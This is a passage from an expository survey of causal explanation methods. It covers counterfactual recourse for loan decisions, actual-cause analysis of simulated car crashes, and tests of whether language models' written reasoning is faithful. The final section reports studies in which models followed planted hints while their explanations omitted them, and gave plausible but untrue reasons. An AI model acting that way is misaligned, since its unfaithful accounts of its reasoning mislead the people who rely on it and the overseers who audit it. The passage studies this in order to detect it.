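The racing results are also less reassuring than their average. When the car turned left, "straight" accounted for about a quarter of the effect, so a driver who read only "turning left" would miss part of the cause. CCW-Net imitated the expert's driving with about 28 times the error of the comparison network (0.0419 against 0.0015), although both cars completed the track.

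Concept labels have to be accurate. In one aircraft test, the share of the effect that came from present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent when 10 per cent of the training data was mislabelled. The network still recognised concepts with about 96 per cent accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure wouldn't notice the drop. Leaving nine-tenths of the data unlabelled, with the rest labelled correctly, lowered the share only to 93.3 per cent.

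A concept's name may also describe its vector incompletely. The vector for "climb" has 16 numbers, and its direction could also carry information about speed or distance. The output would then depend on the "climb" vector partly for reasons other than climbing.

Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the effect of concepts on CCW-Net's output. They don't claim to explain the original network, whose final stage they replaced, or causes in the world. A bank that built such a system to read an applicant's transactions could show that "irregular income" lowered the score, but it would need other evidence to show that irregular income makes people default.

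## Counterfactual explanations and advice a person can act on

A counterfactual explanation shows the fictional applicant what would have been enough, which a list of contributions doesn't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations should give people such explanations to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough.

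The proposal avoids explaining how the model works, because large neural networks can have more than ten million parameters and companies want to keep their formulas secret. A counterfactual explanation describes only how the output depends on the applicant's data, but it can still reveal part of the formula. If the fictional bank told the applicant that either an income of 8 or savings of 3 would have been enough, the applicant could work out that savings count twice as much as income.

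### Finding the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, the bank searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real data, f is the model, y′ is the score needed and d is a measure of distance. The first part penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises changing the data. The bank raises λ until the score is close enough. In the loan example, with the distance measure described below, the best x′ scores 9.74 when λ is 1 and 9.997 when λ is 100.

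Developers can search for counterfactuals with the software that trained the model. The search keeps fixed the weights that training adjusted and changes the input data instead. It requires the model's gradients, so developers need access to the model's internals, but the applicant does not.

To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ, and add up the results. Under the distributions assumed earlier, this deviation is about 1.35 for income and 0.95 for savings. Raising savings from 1 to 3 is therefore a distance of 2.1, and raising income from 4 to 8 is a distance of 3.0, so the nearest counterfactual raises savings to 3 and leaves income at 4. This measure tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the letter short. If the bank instead added up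 squared changes without rescaling them, the nearest counterfactual would be an income of 4.8 and savings of 2.6.

The researchers tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but with unscaled squared distances the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6. Rescaling the distances fixed the grade averages, but for both black students in the examples, the nearest counterfactual that led to an average predicted grade still included being white.

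A counterfactual that changes a person's race is useful evidence that the model relied on race, but the person can't act on it. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

### Ruling out impossible advice

Later researchers constrained the search so that the altered data would resemble a real person's, differ from the original in few features, and change only what the person can change. A feature the person can change is usually called *actionable*, and *recourse* means the actions a person could take to get a better decision.

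*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) applies these constraints to additive scores such as the fictional bank's. It divides each changeable feature into steps and uses integer programming, a standard technique for searching over whole-number choices. The solver either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. A lender should run this check before it uses a model, since some applicants may be unable to change anything the model considers.

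Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several alternatives, because the nearest one may not suit them. Our applicant could have got the loan with savings of 3, an income of 8, or an income of 6 and savings of 2. Sometimes the applicant can change the request rather than their finances. In an example from the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a lender offers to approve a homeowner who accepts a term of 20 years instead of 10.

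### Why the nearest change can be bad advice

Suppose our applicant can't save more from their present income but could look for a better-paid job. If the bank treats income and savings as independent, it will tell them to raise their income from 4 to 8. But an income of 6 would be enough, because their savings would rise too.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued that a bank should model advice as an intervention in the applicant's life. Given a structural causal model, it can predict the result in three steps:

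1. Infer the personal factor from the applicant's record: 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.
2. Set income to the new value, 6, and leave the savings equation alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on income. Savings become 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, and the score becomes 6 + 2 × 2 = 10.

Each extra €1,000 of monthly income adds one point directly and another through savings, so an extra €2,000 a month closes a gap of 4 points. At an income of 8, the applicant would have savings of 3 and a score of 14. To match the bank's counterfactual exactly, they would have to save none of the extra money.

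The action that requires the smallest change also differs from the nearest counterfactual. On the distance measure above, raising income by 2 counts as a change of about 1.5, while raising savings by 2 counts as a change of 2.1. But the equation leaves out the time needed for savings to grow by €10,000, which is at least five months even if the applicant saves the whole raise.

Advice that ignores causes can also understate how much a person needs to change. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need a raise of 0.5 if their spending stayed the same. If they would spend half of any raise, they need a raise of 1, and if they would spend all of it, no raise is enough.

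Karimi and colleagues used German credit data to compare advice that accounts for causes with advice that ignores them. For 50 people whom the model had rejected, the advice that ignored causes required on average 39 per cent more effort with a logistic regression model and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old man following that advice would have had to wait until he was 38. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22.

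The researchers estimated the causal equations by linear regression and then treated them as true. If the equations are true, the causal method can never recommend an action that takes more effort, so the experiment shows only how much effort the method saves when its assumptions hold.

Their approach also separates features that people can't act on from features that can't change. Nobody can directly raise their credit score, for instance, but it may rise if they earn or save more. A search that held credit scores fixed would miss this effect.

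### No guarantee without the true equations

The advice to earn 6 depends on the savings equation. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its success without knowing the true equations, whatever data they have.

To see why, suppose that the original equation holds only for incomes below 5, and that for higher incomes

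savings = 0.5 × income − personal factor.

People who save unusually little on a low income would then save an unusually large amount on a high one. The personal factor is as likely to be 1 above average as 1 below it, so both versions produce the same records. Both would also produce the same distribution of savings if an experimenter gave randomly chosen people an income of 5.

The two versions make different predictions for our applicant, whose personal factor is −1. If the applicant earns 5, the new version predicts savings of 3.5 and a score of 12, while the original predicts savings of 1.5 and a score of 8. If a bank mistakenly relied on the new version, it would advise the applicant to earn 5 and then refuse them again.

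The researchers therefore offer methods that aim for probable success. One averages over many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data, and adds a safety margin. It assumes that background factors are added to each equation and follow a bell curve. Another avoids that assumption by using the action's average effect on people who match the person on every feature the action can't affect.

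The loan example has no such feature to match people on, so the bank would use the average for everyone. Based on that average, an income of 5 would give a score of 10, but our applicant saves less than average and would score only 8. A margin of two standard deviations would raise the target income to 7, which is enough for this applicant but €1,000 a month more than they need.

The researchers tested these methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. They wrote the true equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommendation worked. The cost in the table is for the logistic regression model and measures the size of the change as a percentage of each feature's range.

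| Source of the equations | Success, logistic regression | Success, neural network | Success, random forest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Fitted curves | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

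With logistic regression, advice based on linear relationships failed four times in five, although on average the changes it recommended were only slightly too small. The smallest sufficient change takes a person just to the threshold, so a small error can leave them below it. The safety margins prevented most failures but required larger changes. All the methods started with the correct causal graph, which a real bank may not have.

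Plečko and colleagues question the idea that a second application repeats the first with one thing changed. The applicant's personal factor may be different next year. If the factor's values on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.8, an income of 6 gives our applicant about a 63 per cent chance of approval, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 6.8.

Their view also makes the impossibility result less discouraging. A bank can never observe the same person with two different incomes on the same occasion, but it can observe them before and after a raise. Plečko and colleagues show how to learn from these paired records, and how to test whether the assumed link between the two occasions fits the records.

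### Advice that expires

Even correct advice can fail if the bank retrains its model before the applicant reapplies. Suppose the new formula multiplies savings by 1.8 instead of 2. The applicant who reached an income of 6 and savings of 2 now scores 9.6, and the bank refuses them again.

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that retraining a model on newer data, corrected data or data from other places could invalidate advice from the leading methods, including causal ones. The paper also proves that there is a trade-off between making advice easy to follow and keeping it valid.

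Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for advice that still works under the worst model change within set limits. They prove that the extra change this requires of the person is bounded. If our bank expects the weight on savings to stay above 1.8, it should recommend an income of about 6.2. The extra €210 a month is a small addition for that protection, but the limits are a guess about what the bank will do later.

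Changes in the world, as well as in the model, can make advice fail. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated populations with trends and checked whether advice worked 50 time steps after the start. Existing methods, including those designed to be robust, failed more often when the trend was stronger. If people save only 0.3 of their income, as in the earlier example of rising rents, our applicant will have savings of 0.8 at an income of 6, and a score of 7.6. The paper's own method accounts for the trend, but someone has to forecast it first.

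Advice can also stop being valid because of what other applicants do. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers decisions with limited places, where people who follow the same advice compete with each other. Its method recommends targets that should remain valid for a chosen period.

A lender could also promise to honour its advice until a stated date. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) suggests a way to make this easier. Several models often predict about equally well, so the lender can choose one that approves the people who followed its advice. In the paper's tests, this didn't always work for everyone at once, and the promise doesn't bind other lenders. But it puts some of the burden on the lender, which decides when to retrain.

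### Approval without improvement

Suppose again that savings are only a proxy for job security. If the applicant borrows €20,000 from their aunt for a week, their score rises to 10, but the risk of default stays the same. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call this gaming. In their own example, a hospital uses symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. A visitor with Covid could get in by taking cough drops, but would be just as infectious.

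Their method recommends only actions, such as vaccination, that affect causes of the real outcome. It looks for the least demanding action that has at least a chosen probability γ of improving that outcome. For the decision to change, the decision system must also take the improvement into account, but the bank's formula gives no weight to a permanent job.

If the system's average prediction after the action equals γ, a person's chance of approval is at least

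(γ − t) / (1 − t),

where t is the approval threshold. Approved people have a prediction of at most 1 and the rest at most t, so too few approvals would pull the average below γ. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90 per cent get approval.

König and colleagues tested the improvement-focused method on four simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Where gaming was possible and took little effort, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse almost never improved the real outcome. For a model that predicted programming skill, both methods recommended only polishing a GitHub profile (a public record of a person's code), such as by adding contributions. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort.

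Gaming one model also often failed to work on another. When the researchers fitted new models of similar accuracy to the same data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed either of the ordinary methods. They accepted people who had really improved almost as often as the original model did. All these results assume that the causal knowledge is correct.

König and colleagues argue that a lender has no good way to offer advice that invites gaming. If the lender promises to honour the advice, it commits itself to wrong predictions, and if it doesn't, people who follow the advice may waste their effort. This seems right for loans, where a borrower who defaults is harmed too. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

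Someone who wants to contest a decision needs different information from someone planning a new application. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent partly because it helps people check their data for errors. If the bank mistyped the applicant's income, the correction changes only the income figure, not the savings figure. The bank should therefore use the plain counterfactual for checking the decision and a causal calculation for planning the next application.

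Recent work studies what happens when many people act on advice and the lender retrains its model on the results. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) requires the updated model to accept everyone who followed the advice and would have been accepted by the old model, however many people followed it. Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model a cycle in which advice that ignores causes encourages gaming, the lender's model becomes less accurate, and retraining then makes the advice useless. In their tests on real and partly simulated credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less reason to game them.

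### Equal scores, unequal effort

Two people with the same score may need very different amounts of effort to get a loan. Suppose a second applicant also has an income of 4 and savings of 1, but supports relatives and saves only a tenth of any extra income. Each additional €1,000 a month then adds 1.2 points instead of 2, so this applicant needs an income of about 7.3 instead of 6. If such obligations are more common in one ethnic group, that group has to do more for the same loan.

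An audit that compared only each group's distance from the threshold would miss this, since both applicants are 4 points short. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) instead define fairness, for both groups and individuals, by the effort recourse takes once its causal effects are counted. They show that a model with fair predictions may still offer unfair recourse. They also ask whether society should sometimes address the cause directly instead of changing the model. For the second applicant, that might mean better support for the relatives.

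*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) tries to equalise applicants' effort while training the credit model, and examines the effect on credit risk and profit. The method's usefulness depends on how well the lender can measure effort. A standard cost function gives a €2,000 raise the same score for a nurse and a software engineer, even though the effort needed to get it may differ.

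### Advice on the spot

For the fictional bank, calculating the advice takes one division, 4 / 2 = 2, so a loan officer could give it during the interview. More complicated models require a search. Abolfadl's search typically took just over half a second, which was too slow for instant payments but would go unnoticed in a loan interview.

Causal advice can take much longer to compute. For the random forest in the table above, the researchers tried ten values for each feature. Applicants could change four features directly, so if each could also stay the same, there were 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. Simulating 100 outcomes for each combination, at 0.1 milliseconds per model call, would take about two and a half minutes. With ten changeable features, it would take about eight years. Limiting advice to at most three of the ten features leaves 175 sets of features to consider. For models with gradients,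 a faster search can then find the best values for each set.

*From Search To Sampling* (2025) moves most of the computation to training, as FastSHAP does for Shapley values. Its method trains a model on pairs of rejected and approved cases, and the model then generates recommendations for new applicants without a separate search for each one.

It is harder to know what a particular person can do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) presents a method that lets people set their own limits on what they could change, but tests it with simulated preferences because it had no feedback from real users. No published study appears to follow refused applicants who act on such advice and then reapply. Lenders could start one by recording their advice and the outcome of the next application, which would also supply the paired records that Plečko and colleagues' method needs.

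## Finding the cause of a failure in an autonomous system

After an accident, investigators want to know what caused that particular event. Philosophers call this the actual cause. Worn brakes, for example, tend to cause collisions, but they may have had nothing to do with the one being investigated.

Civil courts test whether the harm would have happened without the fault. This test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the bank recorded the fictional applicant's income as 4 instead of 6 and savings as 1 instead of 2. With both figures correct, the score is 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 and the bank approves the loan. If the bank corrects only one of them, the score is 8 either way and it still refuses. So neither error counts as a cause under the test, although together they led the bank to refuse the loan.

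The test also fails when a backup would have produced the same result. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, but most people would still say that Suzy broke it.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Given a structural causal model, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

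1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition requires a set of variables W, with actual values w, and different values x′ for the facts X, such that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

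This means that the outcome φ does not occur when X is set to x′ and W is held at w. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions from the cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Suppose a driverless car's camera misses a pedestrian (M = 1), its emergency braking is off (B = 1), and the car hits the pedestrian (H = 1). The causes of the collision depend on how the car works.

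If the emergency braking has its own radar, it could have stopped the car without the camera. The ordinary brakes could also have stopped the car if the camera had seen the pedestrian. The collision (H) therefore required both the camera's miss (M) and the emergency braking fault (B), so H = M ∧ B. Changing either M or B to 0 prevents the collision, so each fault is a cause by itself, and the but-for test gives the same answer.

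Now suppose that the car can stop for pedestrians only through its emergency braking, which relies on the camera. Either fault, the camera missing the pedestrian (M) or the braking being off (B), is then enough for a collision, so H = M ∨ B. Changing only one of them doesn't prevent the collision, but changing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and Halpern calls each fault "part of a cause".

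Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each fault would be a cause by itself, because the investigator can suppose that the braking was on, although it wasn't, and then ask whether the camera made a difference. Under the 2015 version, the investigator can hold variables other than the suspected cause only at their actual values. Halpern argues that the 2015 version handles many of the known counterexamples better, but says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

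The rule about actual values also deals with backups. Suppose an engineer objects that the braking fault had no effect because the car never requested emergency braking. We can add two variables to the model. N = 1 means that the car made no braking request, and N always equals M. I = 1 means that the car made a request and the system ignored it, which happens only if B = 1 and N = 0. The car hits the pedestrian if N or I is 1.

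In the accident, N was 1 and I was 0. If M changes to 0 while I stays at 0, there is no collision, so the camera's miss is now a cause by itself. Changing B has no effect, whatever else is held fixed, so the braking fault is no longer part of a cause. This matches the usual judgment about Suzy and Billy. But if the manufacturer repaired only the camera, the car would still hit the next pedestrian the camera saw, because the braking fault would remain.

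### Which obstacles made the car crash

Nobody can write equations like these for a car steered by a neural network. In three 2026 papers, overlapping teams at King's College London and Rice University instead treat the car as a black box and run altered scenes through a simulator.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car that crashes on a track with obstacles. Cyber-physical systems are computer-controlled machines, such as cars and robots. The model has one yes-or-no variable per obstacle, for whether it is present or removed, and one for whether the car crashes in the same way as before. The shape and width of the track stay fixed. An explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.

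Time complicates this, because an obstacle the car never reached can't have caused its crash. The researchers therefore allow an explanation to include only obstacles that the car's sensor had observed. They say a more accurate model would use more variables to represent the order of events, but that this would make the search much harder.

The car's steering and speed also change continuously, so moving any obstacle slightly alters its path. The researchers therefore treat two crashes as the same when the car hits the same obstacle. Requiring an identical path would leave no explanation to find, while accepting any crash might produce an explanation of a different accident.

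An exhaustive search tries every set of observed obstacles. The faster method first removes random selections of obstacles and runs the simulator each time. It then gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility, equal to 1 divided by the size of the smallest set found that includes the obstacle and whose removal changes the outcome. By this formula, the camera and braking faults would each score 1 if both were needed to cause the crash and ½ if either alone was enough. Finally, the method puts obstacles back on an empty track, highest scores first, until the crash recurs, and then looks for a smaller set among them that still causes it.

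The researchers tested this on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, with eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows medians, and the faster search used 200 random trials.

| Obstacles | Obstacles in the explanation | Simulator runs, exhaustive search | Simulator runs, faster search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

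The search that uses random trials is slower than the exhaustive search in simple scenes, because the trials alone take more runs than checking everything. With 15 obstacles, it took about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search and still found explanations of the smallest size. With only 100 random trials, however, it took 1,261 runs for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

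A set of obstacles that is enough to reproduce a crash may not be the right set to remove. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, while removing 1 and 3 together does.

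The researchers call the first kind of set a sufficient explanation and the second a necessary one. In a model this simple, a necessary explanation is an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The two kinds of explanation give opposite answers for the car with the faulty camera:

| | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to produce the collision | Both faults together | Either fault alone |
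| Enough to prevent it, if repaired | Either fault alone | Both faults together |

An engineer who wants more examples of a rare failure needs the first row, and one who wants to prevent it needs the second.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for necessary explanations on 15 types of track, 12 in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. They used 100 crashes per track, with 15 to 19 obstacles each. The search always kept the obstacle the car hit, because removing it would trivially prevent the crash. The guided search took 52 to 2,305 simulator runs, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. This was 5 to 78 per cent fewer than an exhaustive search, and the reduction was generally smaller in MetaDrive.

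They also used the explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car doesn't crash. Their method uses a third of its simulator runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in them. With 400 runs in LiteRacer, this method and moving obstacles at random both succeeded every time, but this method changed the scene less. On one short, narrow track with 15 obstacles, the average change was 0.25, compared with 0.58 for random moves and 0.38 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs.

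Removing an obstacle completely is a crude test, because shifting it slightly might have been enough. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore use each obstacle's position as a variable. They redefine responsibility as

1 / (1 + d),

where d is the size of the smallest change that prevents the crash and involves that obstacle.

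In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so the old measure gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new measure gives them scores from 0.36 to 0.90. The smallest change found for the highest-scoring obstacle was about 0.11, compared with 1.78 for the lowest-scoring one. The three obstacles that reproduce the crash by themselves had the three highest scores.

The team again used 1,500 crashes in the two simulators, this time with 10 to 14 obstacles. The new measure reduced the average number of runs needed to find a sufficient explanation. It also ranked obstacles better in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle number, and tied in the other. A ranking counted as better if it included all the obstacles in each possible explanation earlier.

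These results are useful for choosing test scenes, but they explain less than the word "cause" suggests, because the answer is always a list of obstacles. An engineer can learn from it where the controller fails, but not whether the sensor missed something or the neural network steered badly. To find that out, the engineer would have to include the car's components as variables and be able to change what they do.

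### How long the search takes

Under Halpern's definition, an investigator can change each yes-or-no variable, hold it at its actual value or leave it alone. That makes 3ⁿ combinations for n variables, which is 9 for two variables, about 14 million for 15 and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for 30.

Halpern proved that, under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single given fact is a cause is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed choice of variables to hold fixed, but no known method finds the right choice quickly in every case. Testing a set of several facts is harder, because the computer must also establish that no smaller set would do. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) had shown that deciding causes under the 2005 definition belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

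Causes are easier to check in some engineering models, such as fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, and engineers use them in aerospace and nuclear energy. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) show in *Actual causality in fault trees* that when a tree uses only "and" and "or" gates, checking a proposed cause under the 2015 definition takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. Finding all the causes can still take exponential time.

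The method deletes everything that didn't fail, changes every "and" to "or" and every "or" to "and", and looks for the smallest sets of failures that trigger the altered tree. If either of the car's faults, M or B, was enough, M ∨ B becomes M ∧ B, which takes both faults to trigger, so the pair is the cause. If both faults were needed, M ∧ B becomes M ∨ B, and each fault is a cause by itself. These trees can't include "not", so they can't express that the braking fault had no effect because the car made no request.

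*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) proposes an approximate search for systems without such a tree. At each step, the search keeps only the most promising sets of changes. Keeping more of them makes it slower but more accurate. It can use a simulator in place of equations, and it works even when the same scene can turn out differently between runs. The user must supply a formula that estimates how close a change comes to preventing the outcome, such as how far the car stops from the pedestrian. A poor formula could lead the search away from the real cause.

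None of the simulator-based methods is fast enough to explain a crash while it is happening. When Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for crash-free scenes, 400 simulator runs usually took 7 to 20 minutes on a server processor, or about one to three seconds per run. At that speed, the 2,305 runs in the hardest setting of their search for necessary explanations would take about an hour. More computers could do many runs at once, but the answer would still take at least as long as one run.

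These times are acceptable for an accident investigation that lasts weeks, and a warehouse robot that has stopped safely could perhaps wait a few minutes. During operation, a car could work out causes only from a small model of faults that its engineers had foreseen. A computer can check nine combinations in almost no time. But the first condition requires knowing what happened, and if a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the error may go undetected until somebody examines the recording.

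### What the investigator has to decide

The definition gives an answer only after someone has chosen the variables. In the example where either fault was enough, adding the braking request as a variable changed the cause from both faults to the camera alone. Halpern considers this a strength, because including a mechanism in the model shows that the investigator cares how the outcome came about. That is reasonable for a neutral investigator, but a manufacturer of braking systems would have a reason to include the request, since doing so leaves the camera as the only cause. Investigators should therefore publish their model and state whether the conclusion holds under the plausible alternatives.

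Investigators also have to decide what counts as normal. Suppose a safety driver watches the road at a junction and no pedestrian steps out. Under the 2015 definition, the driver's attention and the pedestrian's absence together caused the safe crossing, because changing both would have led to a collision. A company could use this reasoning to claim that its safety drivers prevent accidents at every empty junction.

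In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argued that structural equations are not enough for this reason, and added assumptions about what normally happens. In a later version by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. An inattentive driver meeting a pedestrian who suddenly steps out is arguably less normal than an uneventful crossing, so the driver's attention no longer counts as a cause.

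Which faults count as causes depends on who defines "normal". Suppose the car's operator always switches off emergency braking during tests. If "normal" means the operator's usual practice, a car with its braking on is less normal than the one in the accident, so the disabled braking doesn't count as a cause. It does count if "normal" means what the manufacturer's instructions require. An investigator should use the manufacturer's standard here, since otherwise an operator could escape blame for a dangerous practice by making it routine.

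Finally, the explanation can be no more accurate than the simulator. All three driving papers explain crashes that happened in the simulator itself, so removing an obstacle and running the scene again shows exactly what would have happened. For a real crash, investigators would first have to reproduce the road, the light and the car's sensor readings closely enough for the simulated car to crash in the same way. Even then, the simulation could be wrong about what would happen in the altered scene, and nobody can repeat the real accident to check.

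The driving papers also assume that the same scene always leads to the same result, but a real camera might miss the same pedestrian in one run out of fifty. Investigators would then have to repeat each altered scene many times and report how much each change reduces the chance of a collision, which multiplies the computing time. They would also need to decide how large a reduction is enough to call something a cause.

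## Reasons written by language models

Suppose the fictional bank replaces its formula with a language model, a neural network that generates text one short piece at a time. The bank gives it the application, asks for a decision with reasons, and within seconds gets the output "Refused, because savings of €10,000 are too low for this income." This explanation uses plain words, states a cause and arrives with the decision. But language models learn from text in which people give reasons, so they can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal, and the model might have produced this one even if low savings did not cause the decision.

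### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model generates each piece of text from all the text before it. If it writes its reasons before its decision, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, the reasons become part of the input for the decision and can affect it. Reasons written after the decision can't affect it, though they may still identify its cause correctly.

Reasons written before an answer can also be irrelevant to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that faithful reasoning must meet several conditions. Every step must matter, so replacing a step with its opposite should change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, not on something else, and the reasoning must mention every critical cause. They also ask for sound logic, but less strictly, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would include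 its errors.

Barez and colleagues report that language models often correct their mistakes in multi-step maths problems without saying so. For example, a model might write "4 + 2 × 1 = 7" and then "the score of 6 is below 10". The conclusion is right, but the 6 can't have come from the step before it.

### Adding a hint

The basic way to test whether an explanation is complete is to change something in the input and check whether the stated reasons mention it. The bank could submit the same application twice, once with a note from the branch manager saying "I'd refuse this one." If the model reliably approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, the note caused the refusal, and an explanation that mentions only savings is incomplete, however sensible it sounds.

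Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

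In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They put an answer into the prompt as a hint and looked at cases where it influenced the model's choice. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

Later results are higher for some models, but they vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. On average, their reasoning was faithful in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its 2025 figure.

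That difference doesn't show that reasoning has become more honest, because the result depends heavily on who or what judges the text. When *Lie to Me* used a second method of judging, a small model's faithfulness score rose from 56.9 to 80.2 per cent, while that of a larger model from the same family fell from 81.0 to 71.9. The change of method thus reversed which of the two models was rated more faithful.

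Which text the affected person receives also matters. Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, and reports that they diverged in 55.4 per cent of them. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best score in *Lie to Me*, the figure was 92.5 per cent. This would make sense if its working text usually mentions the hint and its answer usually doesn't. A loan applicant would normally see only the answer.

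*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions like those in American medical licensing exams. It added a hint that named a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
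| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it is unsurprising that they followed such a blunt hint. Their failure to mention it is more worrying, because a doctor who read only the explanation could not tell that a stray line in the notes had determined the diagnosis. A program searched the explanations for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones. Always putting the correct answers to the example questions in the same position, as in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, had almost no effect on these newer models.

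### Removing the reasons a model gives

Researchers can also check whether the reasons a model does state affected its answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical questions, then removed the concepts the models had cited as reasons to see whether their answers changed. In one case, a model diagnosed a newborn and cited five clinical concepts. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the unusual facial features did not. Across all models and questions, removal changed the answer for 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts.

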